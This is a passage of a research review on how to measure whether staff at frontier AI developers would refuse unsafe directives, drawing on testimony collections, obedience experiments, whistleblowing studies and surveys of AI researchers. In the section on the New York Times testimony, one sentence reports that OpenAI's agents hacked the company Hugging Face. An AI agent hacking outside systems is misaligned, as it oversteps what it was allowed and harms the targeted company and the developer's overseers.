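Quotas are a partial remedy. A researcher with time for 24 interviews could choose four teams, such as safety, training, product and servers, and look in each for two people who objected to a decision, two who had doubts but complied, and two who had no doubts. This ensures that the study includes people who complied. However, the researcher could not use the sample to report that a third of staff objected, because the quotas fixed that share in advance. Within each quota, people who agree to talk may still differ from those who decline.

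Employees who had doubts but complied are the hardest to find, because no petition or news story lists them. If an engineer says that she refused to prepare a release, the interviewer can ask who prepared it instead and approach that person. Developers also publish papers and model reports with long lists of contributors, who are named regardless of their opinions. Researchers can write to a random sample of these contributors and offer to pay them for their time, which may attract some who aren't trying to promote a view.

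Researchers should check each account against evidence other than the interviewee's memory. A dated message, a calendar entry or the company's published test results can confirm when an event happened. If a document is private, the interviewer can look at it without keeping a copy. A second witness helps only if that person saw the event, so interviewers should ask whether each person saw it or heard about it. In a New York Times report carried by the Irish Times, AI workers joked about losing count of their group chats on safety. Five people in the same chat may all repeat one colleague's story.

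The manager who gave an order can also provide evidence about what happened. OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026 gave incompatible accounts of why they were dismissed, and a study that interviewed only one side would have missed the disagreement.

### From stories to categories

To compare accounts, researchers place each one on the scale of responses. Two raters should do this using written rules, without knowing each other's choices. The rules have to cover ambiguous cases. For example, an engineer who asked for the order in writing but kept working while she waited could be classified as delaying or as complying with an objection. Raters should classify what the person did, whatever the person calls it. If two interviewees describe the same event, researchers should count it once.

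Some agreement between the readers will be due to chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers sort 40 accounts into "resisted" and "did not resist". Each puts 12 accounts, or 30 per cent, under "resisted", and they agree on 34 of the 40, or 85 per cent. If they assigned the labels at random in the same proportions, they would be expected to agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 58 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The readers should then discuss the six disputed accounts and publish both the original agreement and any change to the rules. Kappa measures only how consistently the readers apply the rules, so it can be high even when the accounts are false.

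Even when interviews are coded perfectly, they can't show what percentage of staff resisted. If 9 of 24 interviewees resisted, that result describes only the 24 people selected for interviews. "Many staff said" is even vaguer, because it leaves out both how many people said it and how many could have. For example, Gladstone's report, as TIME quotes it, claims that "many" technical staff privately judged their companies' security inadequate against a sophisticated attacker, which could mean 10 people or 500.

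Source counts can also change as other outlets repeat them. The Axios report by Mills relied on more than two dozen sources, some of them outside Anthropic and OpenAI. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, stayed close to this, describing interviews with anonymous sources familiar with the debates. But Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to ‘Trick Us’* (2026) described the sources as more than two dozen employees. Its subheading also said that 24 sources called their bosses out of touch, though the article attributes that view to only some of them. A reader could conclude that 24 employees had criticised their executives, which Axios never reported.

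### Four bodies of testimony

Gladstone's interviews are the oldest of four prominent collections of testimony from AI staff. The company's *AI Action Plan* (2024) took thirteen months and drew on conversations with more than 200 people, only some of whom worked at AI developers. The total includes officials from three governments, cloud providers, safety organisations and security experts, along with "formal and informal contacts" at the developers. VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* adds that the people from the developers included executives as well as researchers.

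Gladstone also gathered concerns rather than sampling employees' opinions. Harris told TIME that the project had served as a clearing house for researchers who doubted their organisations were on course to avoid catastrophe. Gladstone AI later described its investigation as the first to collect reports from whistleblowers at these companies. Some contacts may have come through friends, since Harris says in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that talks with "friends at the frontier labs" had shaped the founders' views before the project began. The TIME article seeks sources in the same way, with a notice inviting lab employees who have concerns to contact its author.

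Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems, published video interviews with current and former lab staff in September 2026. It is the most open of the four about how it found its speakers. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade says in its FAQ that it approached people through its contacts and that those with something to say were most likely to agree. It also says that safety teams are over-represented. Palisade had recorded 22 interviews and published 12.

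If 9 of the 12 published speakers shared some view, that would be 75 per cent of those on the site, but the share among all 22 could be anywhere from 41 to 86 per cent, depending on the ten who were not published. Palisade also has its own position. It says it broadly agrees with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic over safety, and Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* lists reaching the public through video among the organisation's plans. The only speaker who had worked at Anthropic is Jeffrey Ladish, whom The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food* introduces as the executive director of Palisade, which chose the speakers.

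The two newspaper-style investigations give less detail about how interviewees were selected. The New York Times spoke to a dozen employees across Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google in the week of Coxon's resignation, when worried staff had the most reason to talk. The Irish Times' reprint doesn't explain how the reporters found them, but it does give the number of people who supported particular claims. Nine described employees gathering after OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July, and six said that some workers were urging executives to pause. Giving numbers is better practice than writing "many", but six out of twelve does not mean that half the staff were urging a pause, and the other six may not have known about it. Mills gives a total for the Axios report but doesn't say how many people supported each claim.

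| Testimony | Who chose the speakers | Whether they are named | Questions about refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone AI, 2024 | Gladstone, partly through informal contacts | No, and neither are their companies | None reported |
| New York Times, September 2026 | The reporters, by an unstated method | The dozen are not; the article also quotes named staff, mostly from public posts | None reported |
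| Palisade Research, September 2026 | Palisade, through its own contacts | Yes, on camera | None reported, but some explain why they stay |
| Axios, November 2026 | The reporter, by an unstated method | No | None reported |

Anonymity lets people say things that could get them fired, but it makes their accounts hard to check. Because Gladstone withheld even the companies' names, outsiders can't look for a second witness to the "lax approach to safety" that one person described. Anonymity also prevents anyone from totaling the number of people interviewed across collections. The dozen people who spoke to the New York Times may be among the two dozen who spoke to Axios, and some may also have appeared in Palisade's videos.

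Named speakers are easier to question, and their interests are easier to see. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers in one of the Palisade videos to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her. But current employees know that their employer will watch, so they are unlikely to admit on camera to having quietly slowed a project.

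All four collections are mainly about what staff believe. They are good evidence that some people inside these companies judge their employers' work dangerous, but they contain very little about what those people then do. In the New York Times report, the closest example is a public appeal by Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, who encouraged those still in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

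In his Palisade interview, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk of extinction, and that his leaving would not stop the companies from building these systems. This gives a condition for resigning but leaves open what he would do if a manager gave him a single task that he thought increased the risk. An interviewer using the critical-incident method would have asked whether that had ever happened and, if so, what he did.

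## How far stated intentions predict conduct

Psychologists have studied the gap between intentions and behaviour by describing an experiment to one group of people, asking them what would happen, and running it on a different group.

### Prediction and behaviour in the laboratory

The experiment that comes closest to testing an unsafe directive took place at VU University Amsterdam. In *To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012), an experimenter asked each of 149 students for the names of a few fellow students. He then described a study of sensory deprivation in Rome, in which all six participants had panicked and some had hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, but the researchers had carried on. He said he wanted to repeat the study in Amsterdam, and asked the student to write a message persuading the people they had named to take part. The message had to be enthusiastic,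 use at least two words from a list that included "exciting" and "superb", and leave out harmful effects. He then left the student alone for seven minutes in a room with a computer, a mailbox, and forms for reporting the study to an ethics committee.

The researchers described this situation in detail to another 138 students and asked each student what they would do and what the average student would do.

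| | Obeyed | Refused | Reported the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted for themselves | 3.6% | 31.9% | 64.5% |
| Predicted for the average student | 18.8% | 43.9% | 37.3% |
| What participants did | 76.5% | 14.1% | 9.4% |

Compliance was even more common than the last row shows, because nine of the 14 students who reported the study had already written the message. In total, 123 of the 149 students (83 per cent) did what the experimenter asked.

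One group of students made the predictions and another took part, so the study can't show how many individuals would have acted against their own predictions. Inattention may also explain part of the gap between predicted and actual reporting. The students who made predictions could read about the forms at leisure, while the participants heard about them in passing. The experimenter noticed that most of those who refused had made up their minds in the first room and then took little interest in anything else. But inattention can't explain why so few refused, because refusing didn't require a form.

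The predictions about the average student were more accurate but still underestimated obedience by 58 percentage points. Asking engineers what their colleagues would do may therefore remove some self-flattery but leave most of the error.

Stanley Milgram's earlier experiments at Yale involved a much more serious act. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), he recruited 40 men for what they believed was a study of memory. An experimenter told each man to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time on a panel of 30 that ran from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. He pounded on the wall at 300 and 315 volts, then made no sound.

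Milgram asked 14 psychology students to forecast how many of 100 Americans would give shocks up to 450 volts. Their average forecast was 1.2 per cent, and none went above 3 per cent. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men (65 per cent) went to 450 volts. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 50 to 80 per cent, but even its lower end is far above the highest forecast. The students were predicting what strangers would do, so their error shows that people misjudge the situation, not that they overrate themselves.

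Psychiatrists badly underestimated obedience in either version of Milgram's experiment, but accounts of his work often mix figures from different versions. In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram reports that 25 of 40 men gave the highest shock and that psychiatrists expected about one person in a thousand to do so. However, the psychiatrists were predicting how people would respond to a learner who demands to be freed at 150 volts, and the learner in the 1963 paper was silent until 300. The Open University gives an average stopping point of 368 volts, whereas the results in the 1963 paper average 405.

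Other experiments have found much less obedience. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010), in *Defying unjust authority*, told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to someone who kept failing a task. Only 30 per cent followed the commands, and most of the others refused at some point. Compliance ranged from 30 to 77 per cent across three experiments, so researchers have no standard correction for what people say they would do.

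### What employees say and do about wrongdoing

Most of the evidence from outside the laboratory concerns whistleblowing about fraud or waste, which differs from refusing an order. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing correlated more strongly with intending to report than with actually reporting. Studies of intentions therefore tend to make conduct look more predictable than it is. One possible reason is that people who describe their values and intentions on the same questionnaire can keep the two consistent.

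Researchers still mainly study intentions. Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues (2021), in *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, reviewed 217 studies, of which 117 used a hypothetical scenario, 70 asked for general views, and only 30 looked at past events. The findings often conflict. For example, five studies found that women were more willing to report, and seven found that men were. Several studies linked moral conviction or moral reasoning to stronger intentions. In the Amsterdam experiment, however, none of six personality traits, including honesty, distinguished the students who obeyed from those who didn't. Only 35 students refused or reported, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

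*Intention without action?* (Oelrich, 2021) compared real and imagined cases in a survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Roughly one in five had suspected a serious economic crime at their current company, and the survey asked them whether they had reported it. The others imagined such a case and rated how likely they were to report it, from 1 to 5.

Oelrich scored real reporters as 5 and people who had stayed silent as 1. The 233 people with a real case averaged 2.70, so about 42 per cent of them had reported it. The 935 people with an imagined case averaged 3.35. If 1 means no chance of reporting and each step up the scale adds 25 percentage points, that average is about 59 per cent. People don't use rating scales so exactly, but on this reading the gap is about 16 points, far smaller than in Amsterdam. The employees had the advantage of imagining an event in a workplace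 they knew. Some people with real cases may also have claimed to have reported when they hadn't, which would make the gap look smaller than it was.

Fear of retaliation seemed to matter more in real cases than in imagined ones. Each extra point on the fear scale lowered the reporting score by 0.32 in real cases and 0.08 in imagined ones. Much of this fourfold difference comes from the scoring, because answers about real cases could only be 1 or 5 and so varied more. Dividing each effect by the standard deviation of its own group's answers gives about 0.16 and 0.07, which makes the effect roughly twice as large in real cases. When Oelrich compared real cases only with people who had chosen 1 or 5 for the imagined case, the difference was no longer statistically significant. People who stayed silent may also remember more fear than they felt, because it gives them a reason for their silence.

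Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found that the factors they studied were more weakly related to action than to stated intention, while Oelrich found that one factor, fear, was probably more strongly related to action. The two results are compatible, because the first summarises many factors across studies with different designs. Given these results, researchers cannot assume that a factor will affect conduct as much as it affects survey answers.

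People also misjudge what would influence them. Chicago Booth Review's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes an experiment by Dungan, Young and Waytz with 150 people from many professions. Participants were consistently poor at predicting how much loyalty and concern for others mattered to whistleblowing, and they appeared to overestimate the importance of organisational factors. Oelrich reached the opposite conclusion about one such factor, company compliance programmes, but that finding did not hold in every test. Asking engineers "What would make you refuse?" is therefore less reliable than randomly varying a feature of the scenario and seeing whether their answers change.

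The largest workplace surveys come from the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects the fair treatment of federal employees. Its report *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) compares a 1992 survey of more than 13,000 employees with a 2010 survey of more than 40,000. The share who had personally observed illegal or wasteful activity in the past year fell from 17.7 to 11.1 per cent, and those who observed it became slightly more likely to report it. In both years, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report perceived reprisals or threats. The Board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) reports that in a 1980 survey, 55 per cent of identified reporters believed nothing had happened to them as a result, and about 11 per cent said they received credit.

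These figures don't show what would happen to a silent employee who spoke up, because people who expect severe punishment are probably less likely to report. Perceptions can also change quickly. Government Executive's *Feds Reported ‘Notable Levels’ of Perceived Banned Personnel Practices in 2021* (2023) puts perceived retaliation for whistleblowing at 8.1 per cent in 2010, 14.3 per cent in 2016 and 6.5 per cent in 2021. If fear affects conduct, intentions recorded in one of those years might have predicted conduct poorly in the next.

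Refusal has a closer equivalent in hazardous industries, where some employers give workers "stop-work authority", the right to halt a job that looks dangerous. A record of how often workers who saw a danger used that right would be better evidence than a survey about fraud. A count of stoppages alone would not be enough, because a site with none may have had no dangers, or nobody willing to act on them. Related research covers a milder act called "safety voice", which means speaking up constructively about safety at work. *See something, say something*, by Tedone, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, pooled 49 studies of safety voice with 50,856 participants. A worker who mentions a frayed cable and goes on using it has spoken up but has not stopped the job.

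### Why people comply when they expected to refuse

People risk nothing by saying in a survey that they would refuse. At work, an engineer may not feel what she could lose until her manager is waiting for an answer, and the penalty can follow soon after. According to the Project On Government Oversight's *Caught Between Conscience and Career*, 72 per cent of private-sector employees who suffered retaliation said it came within three weeks of their disclosure. But the risk of a penalty cannot fully explain the gap between what people say they would do and what they do. Milgram's men kept their $4.50 whatever they did, and the Amsterdam students could withdraw without penalty, although the experimenter mentioned the prospect of paid work.

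Gradual escalation is another pressure. The men in Milgram's experiment had usually reached 105 volts in a practice round before the main session, and each later step added only 15 volts. Someone who has just given 285 volts has no obvious reason to object to 300. Nine of the 14 men who refused did so immediately after one of the two shocks at which the learner pounded on the wall, and everyone who went beyond 375 volts continued to the end. This suggests people tend to stop when something noticeably changes, and that stopping becomes harder once they have passed that point.

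A release can escalate in a similar way, with a team shortening one safety test, postponing another, and then shipping a model with a known fault. If a survey describes only the final decision, that decision will stand out more to respondents than it would to someone who had agreed to the earlier ones. Still, most students complied with the Amsterdam experimenter even though he made his whole request at once, so people can comply without escalation.

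Participants also shifted responsibility to the person in charge. One obedient student in Amsterdam explained, "It was expected of me, that's why I continued." Students who refused were more likely to describe the decision as their own. Both groups gave their reasons afterwards, so some may be excuses. In a company, responsibility can also be spread across colleagues. If one engineer converts the code, another runs the tests and a third starts the release, each can believe that someone else made the decision.

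Deference is hard to reproduce on a questionnaire because nobody presses the respondent to comply. When a man in Milgram's experiments hesitated, the experimenter urged him on with up to four replies, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". Milgram counted a man as defiant only if he still refused after the fourth. A man who objected three times and then continued counted as obedient, though on a scale for AI staff he would be classed as complying with an objection. Many of the men sweated, trembled or stuttered as they went on, which is a reason not to treat an engineer's visible unhappiness about an order as a sign that he or she will refuse it.

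Finally, people may doubt that the order is harmful. Milgram's experimenter told anyone who asked that the shocks caused no permanent tissue damage. In Amsterdam, the students heard that a university committee was still considering the study. Both statements gave participants some reason to think that someone more knowledgeable was managing the risk. The Psychologist, summarising research by Miceli and colleagues (2012), says whistleblowers weigh whether they have enough evidence and leverage to stop the wrongdoing. It also warns that colleagues who dismiss a concern can discourage them from raising it. An engineer who becomes convinced that the failed test was flawed can comply without breaking her promise to refuse unsafe orders, because she no longer thinks this one is unsafe.

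### When staff look more compliant than they are

People can also resist more than they say they will. The economist Timur Kuran used preference falsification to explain why the Communist governments of Eastern Europe looked stable until 1989 and then collapsed within months. Many people who privately opposed these governments had pretended to support them, so opponents could not see how many others agreed with them. Once some protested openly, it became safer for others to join.

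Other people's conduct can strongly affect whether someone refuses. In one of Milgram's later experiments, about 90 per cent of participants refused to continue after seeing others refuse, compared with 35 per cent in his 1963 experiment, where each man faced the experimenter alone.

An anonymous survey may not detect employees' readiness to refuse an unsafe directive if others do. Anonymity may lead an engineer to reveal her views, but if asked what she would do today, she may truthfully answer that she would comply, because nobody else is objecting. The survey could therefore underestimate how many people would refuse together, even while it overestimates how many would refuse alone.

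Preference falsification is hard to establish in advance, though, because a workforce full of hidden objectors looks the same from the outside as one that sincerely approves of the company's plans. Even a sudden revolt would not prove that the objections already existed, since people can change their minds when respected colleagues refuse, or simply copy them. Milgram's result fits any of these explanations. Researchers can make some progress by asking respondents separately what they think of an order, what they would do alone, and what they would do if two colleagues had already refused. If many engineers judge the order unsafe and would comply alone but refuse once colleagues had, a small protest could spread quickly.

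### What carries over to AI developers

Unlike the men in Milgram's experiment, an engineer at a frontier developer has professional knowledge of the work, a financial stake in its success and colleagues to consult.

Some of the differences should make refusal easier. The engineer can often inspect the failed test herself, take several days to think, and discuss it with people she trusts. Her skills may be scarce enough that competitors would hire her and the company would rather negotiate than lose her. Other differences should make refusal harder. She may lose shares, a visa or a project she has spent years on, whereas the laboratory volunteers could walk away and never see the experimenter again. The possible victims of a release are also distant and may never exist, so she will not hear them pounding on the wall, as the volunteers did.

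The bargaining power that comes with a critical role makes refusal more effective, but it may not make an employee more likely to refuse. In Oelrich's survey, neither seniority nor length of service predicted whether employees reported real cases. The analysis covered only 215 people, so it could have missed a modest effect. Seniority is also an imperfect measure of bargaining power, because a senior manager may be easier to replace than a junior engineer with rare skills.

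Obedience may also depend on whether people share the authority's aims. *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* disputes the usual interpretation of Milgram's experiments, that ordinary people will harm a stranger simply because an authority tells them to. If his volunteers continued partly because they believed in the research, staff at AI developers may likewise follow a risky order willingly if they believe that their company's success will make the world safer. Staff who have lost that belief may be much less obedient than the volunteers were.

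Different groups also behave differently in the same experiment. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* (2025) compared 53 military officer cadets with civilians who had received orders to give someone shocks. Depending on the version of the experiment, 62 to 66 per cent of the cadets refused in at least a tenth of the trials, compared with 71 to 75 per cent of the civilians. The result also depends on how often someone must refuse to count as disobedient. Every cadet refused at least once, but only six refused more than 90 per cent of the time. How much reassurance a company could take from its engineers' objections would likewise depend on how often they object.

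### Where hypothetical choices have matched real ones

Survey answers can closely match real choices, although Bocchiaro and his co-authors regard scenario studies as a source of "spurious conclusions", at least for complex and unfamiliar situations. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) compared hypothetical and real choices in Switzerland, where some municipalities had held referendums on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship. Voters had received official descriptions of the applicants. The researchers gave a sample from the same population descriptions of invented applicants, and compared how much each characteristic changed support in the survey and in the real votes. The effects were similar. They matched best when respondents compared two applicants side by side, with survey estimates on average within about 2 percentage points of the referendum effects.

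The Swiss survey had two advantages over a survey about refusal. Reading a description and choosing an answer is very close to what a voter does, and voting in secret carries no personal penalty. Refusing a manager is very different from answering a survey, and it can end a career. The study also tested whether the survey correctly estimated the effects of characteristics, which is different from testing whether it correctly estimated the overall level of support.

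Vignette experiments with AI staff are therefore likely to be more reliable for comparing directives than for estimating how many people would refuse them. If engineers object more often when a model could help to make a biological weapon than when it could leak private data, that difference may well hold for real orders. Estimates of how much losing a stock award would deter them are less reliable, because respondents only have to imagine the loss. The percentage who say they would refuse is the least reliable result. Researchers could also borrow the side-by-side design by showing engineers two orders and asking which they would be more likely to refuse. This would not produce a refusal rate, but it would make it harder for respondents to simply say they would refuse every order.

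### Questions that narrow the gap

The studies above didn't compare question forms, so the case for any particular form rests mainly on why predictions fail.

Asking employees what they did the last time a request seemed unsafe, as in a critical-incident interview, is better than asking what they would do about an imagined one, because they have already had to deal with a manager, the possible consequences and their own doubts. However, relevant events may be rare. Of the federal employees who had observed wrongdoing in the 2010 survey, 4.6 per cent said the most serious case was a danger to public health or safety, which is about 0.5 per cent of all employees. At the same rate, a developer with 1,500 technical staff would have about eight such people a year.

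AI staff may face safety disputes more often than civil servants do, and researchers can find more cases by asking about smaller acts, such as declining to sign off on a test or delaying a launch. But an employee who once delayed a minor feature for a day would not necessarily refuse an unsafe directive from the head of research.

If an engineer says she would refuse an unsafe directive, researchers can ask whom she would tell, what she would say, and how long she could manage without her salary. Someone with no answers may still refuse, but she has probably not considered what it would involve. A fluent respondent can invent a good plan on the spot, so it helps to ask which steps they have already taken, such as reading the company's policy or speaking to a lawyer. The questions may also change later conduct, because working out how to refuse could make refusing easier.

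Respondents' answers are more informative if they have to give something up to make them. For example, researchers could pay each participant $100 and let them privately donate any part of it to a legal fund for employees who refuse unsafe work. But $100 would mean little to a well-paid engineer, and a donor may want other people to refuse without being willing to do it personally.

A conditional pledge is closer to the real decision than a general promise is. Engineers could promise an independent organisation that they will not work on models that have failed a particular safety test, and the organisation would publish their names only if 40 people signed. Signing is risky because the pledge may take effect, but nobody has to object alone. Researchers could also count the people prepared to act together, which they cannot do from general promises or records of solitary refusals. However,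 collecting the pledges would help staff to organise, and so would increase the readiness to resist that researchers were trying to measure.

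## What surveys of AI workers have found

Three surveys from 2019 and 2020 asked people who build AI or other software what they would do, or had done, about work they objected to. None sampled the staff of frontier developers as a group, and none asked specifically about the release of an unsafe model. How well their figures apply to today's developers depends on who answered and what they were asked.

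### Machine-learning researchers and military projects

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) has the most detailed list of possible actions. In September and October 2019, the team emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading AI conferences, and gave one respondent in ten a $250 gift card by lottery. Of those invited, 524 (17 per cent) completed at least part of the survey.

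A computer picked two of three military uses of AI for each respondent. The three uses were lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose targets and fire on their own once a person has switched them on; surveillance tools for intelligence agencies; and software for military logistics, such as storing and transporting weapons and food. Respondents said whether they supported or opposed researchers in their country working on each of the two. Those who opposed the research were then told to suppose that their own organisation had decided to do it, and were asked, "Which, if any, of the following actions would you take?" They could tick several. The table gives the percentage of opponents who ticked each action.

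| Action | Weapons (225 opponents) | Surveillance (115 opponents) | Logistics (40 opponents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Actively avoid working on the project | 74.6 | 73.9 | 72.5 |
| Express concern to a superior involved in the decision | 69.2 | 72.2 | 62.5 |
| Sign a petition | 61.2 | 61.7 | 52.5 |
| Join a public protest | 39.7 | 33.9 | 22.5 |
| Speak out anonymously to the media or online | 33.9 | 33.0 | 25.0 |
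| Speak out publicly to the media or online | 34.4 | 35.7 | 22.5 |
| Resign or threaten to resign | 42.0 | 27.0 | 17.5 |

Zhang and colleagues also give each action as a share of everyone who answered about that use. Of the 306 people who answered about weapons, 55 per cent said they would avoid the project, 31 per cent would resign or threaten to, and 25 per cent would speak out publicly. The paper's summary attributes the last two figures only to "researchers", so a reader could take them for shares of all 524 respondents.

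Like the resistance rate for an unsafe directive, these results can be split into the share of people who object and the share of objectors who would act. The share of all respondents who would resign or threaten to is 31 per cent for weapons, 11 per cent for surveillance and 2.5 per cent for logistics. Most of this twelvefold range comes from differences in how many people object. The share who object falls from 74 per cent for weapons to 14 per cent for logistics, a factor of about five, while the share of objectors who would resign or threaten to falls by a factor of 2.4.

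Roughly three-quarters of opponents would avoid the project, whether it was for weapons, surveillance or logistics. The share who would resign varied much more, perhaps because people objected to weapons more intensely. Of those who opposed weapons work, 79 per cent opposed it "strongly", compared with 49 per cent for surveillance and 43 per cent for logistics. A survey about unsafe directives should therefore ask whether respondents think there is a risk and how serious they think it is.

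### Limits of the 31 per cent figure

Four in five respondents worked in academia and about a third in industry, some in both. A third were doctoral students. For many respondents, "your organization" was a university, so they were imagining a campus research project rather than an instruction from a company manager. A student who threatens to leave also faces different risks from an engineer who would lose company shares.

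Academics and industry researchers opposed weapons work about equally, with averages of −1.31 and −1.29 on a scale from −2 to 2. They might still act differently, but the published tables don't break down respondents' likely actions by workplace. Of the 306 people who answered about weapons, 82 worked in industry, so a separate figure for them would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

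Non-response could also have changed the result. Zhang and colleagues compared respondents with a random sample of 446 people who had not replied. Respondents had shorter publication records and were more likely to work in academia, but the researchers saw no worrying bias overall. The survey also covered AI forecasts and immigration, which makes it less likely that people took part because of strong views about the military. Still, the comparison relied on public facts such as workplace and citations, which don't indicate how willing someone is to resign.

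About 438 people, or 14 per cent of those invited, reached the military questions. If 31 per cent of them would resign or threaten to resign over weapons, and the other invited researchers were half as likely to do so, the figure for everyone invited would be about 18 per cent.

The 81 people who did not oppose weapons work never saw the list of actions, and all of them count as people who would not act in the 31 per cent figure. That is probably right for the 22 who supported the work, but some of the 55 who were neutral or didn't know might have joined in once colleagues objected.

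Opponents of weapons work ticked an average of about three and a half of the seven actions, so the percentages can't be added together. The share of the 306 who ticked either speaking out publicly or resigning (or threatening to) could be anywhere from 31 to 56 per cent, depending on how many ticked both. The answers also don't show what anyone would do first, or whether someone who ticked "resign or threaten to resign" would do more than threaten. Someone who ticked it might have meant it as a last resort after a petition had failed.

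The list also had no option for openly declining the work. "Actively avoid working on the project" could mean telling a manager no, asking for a transfer, or keeping quiet and volunteering for something else. Only the first is refusal, and a manager might never notice the last. The 55 per cent figure for avoiding weapons work is therefore an unreliable estimate of how many would refuse it.

The question left out the personal consequences of acting, so respondents could assume that their employer would respect an objection or that another employer would hire them. It also presented the organisation's decision as already made, without specifying who had made it or whether colleagues had objected.

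The military subject also makes the findings harder to apply to decisions about releasing a model. People can oppose an autonomous weapon on principle, without seeing a test result, because it is designed to use force. Engineers deciding whether a model is safe to release have to judge how likely it is to cause harm, and they may disagree even if they share the same principles. Surveillance, which 40 per cent of respondents opposed, may be closer to this kind of divided case than weapons are, but that is a guess.

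The survey question closest to a release decision was about publishing research. It described a policy under which senior authors would spend at least an hour discussing the ethics of publishing potentially harmful work, with a real possibility of withholding some of it. Of the 373 people asked, 59 per cent agreed that research institutions should do this, and about a third disagreed. There was no follow-up question about what they would do if their employer published without such a discussion.

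### Industry employees and defence contracts

*“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a smaller survey that focused on people working at companies. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University used LinkedIn profiles to find employees with AI skills in six US metropolitan areas. It emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May 2020 and received 160 responses, a rate of 4 per cent. Of the respondents, 38 per cent felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the US Department of Defense, nearly 40 per cent felt neutral and fewer than a quarter felt negative.

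In an experiment within the survey, 118 respondents each read about one of five contracts that their employer might bid for. Two involved predicting extreme weather for disaster relief, two involved augmented-reality headsets for soldiers in battle, and one involved the department's office work. Overall, 64 per cent were willing to work on their contract, including 86 per cent of those who read about US disaster relief and 42 per cent of those who read about US battlefield headsets. The 42 per cent is only 8 of 19 people, so its margin of error is about 22 points.

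The researchers then asked what respondents would do if their employer did bid. Across all five contracts, 36 per cent said they would express interest in joining the project, 24 per cent would do nothing and 20 per cent would avoid working on it. The least common choices were protesting publicly, speaking out publicly against the bid, and resigning or threatening to resign.

The 20 per cent figure averages over very different contracts, so it does not measure the share who would avoid work they objected to. Of the 118 people, 47 had read about disaster relief, which most were happy to work on. Among those who read about battlefield headsets, avoiding the project was the most common choice.

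Resignation looks much less popular here than among the machine-learning researchers, but the question went to different groups in the two surveys. Aiken and colleagues asked everyone, including people who liked the contract, and included supportive actions among the possible answers. A fairer comparison is with all the researchers who were asked, 31 per cent of whom said they would resign or threaten to resign over weapons, but only 2.5 per cent over logistics. A headset for soldiers is also a less extreme case than a weapon that picks its own targets. Employees may have been more reluctant because they had company jobs to lose, but the surveys differ in too many other ways to show that.

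Only 4 per cent of those invited responded, so the respondents could easily have been unrepresentative. Aiken and colleagues tried an invitation that did not mention defence or security, and it made no discernible difference to the number of replies, which suggests that the subject was not what put most people off. The respondents resembled the invited group in location and size of employer, but the researchers warn that their attitudes may still have differed.

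CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares these results with a separate survey by RAND, a research organisation, and notes that most technology professionals in both were comfortable with defence projects. This agreement makes it less likely that the willingness was a fluke of one small sample, but it doesn't help estimate how many of the unwilling would resist.

Many employees may never have faced such a choice. According to CSET, only 27 per cent had ever worked directly on a project funded by the Department of Defense. Employees also can't object to a customer they don't know about, and only 17 per cent said they always knew who was funding their projects, while 31 per cent knew more than half the time.

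Aiken and colleagues asked whether concerns about working with the department had ever affected respondents' decisions. The most common effects were on where they worked and which projects they took. If people who object strongly to a developer's plans never apply for a job there, a survey of its staff will find a smaller share who might refuse directives than a survey of the whole profession would.

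### What UK technology workers said they had done

In *People, Power and Technology*, Miller and Coldicutt (2019) asked instead about past conduct. They worked for Doteveryone, a British think tank that promoted responsible technology. The polling company Ipsos MORI surveyed 1,010 UK technology workers online for them in February and March 2019.

The survey asked whether respondents had experienced decisions at work about the design, creation or marketing of a technology that they felt could harm people or society. Of the 1,010 respondents, 287 (28 per cent) had. They could then choose from a list of actions they might have taken:

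| Action | Share of the 287 |
|---|---|
| Raised the concern with colleagues | 51% |
| Raised it with a manager or human resources | 47% |
| Reported it to an external body | 29% |
| Left the company as a result | 18% |
| Did nothing | 10% |

The 18 per cent represents 53 people, or about 5 per cent of the whole sample. The question didn't specify a period, so the figure includes anyone who had ever left a company over such a decision and can't be used as an annual rate. The sample included only people still working in the technology industry, so the figure also misses those who had left it.

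Respondents had a wide range of harms in mind. Some worried that products were addictive, reduced social contact or would put people out of work, while others mentioned poor security. One complained that a product "was not properly tested" and that the company had put it on the market too quickly, which is close to an unsafe release. The published figures don't separate such cases from the rest, and they don't show how many respondents had been told to do the work themselves or how many declined.

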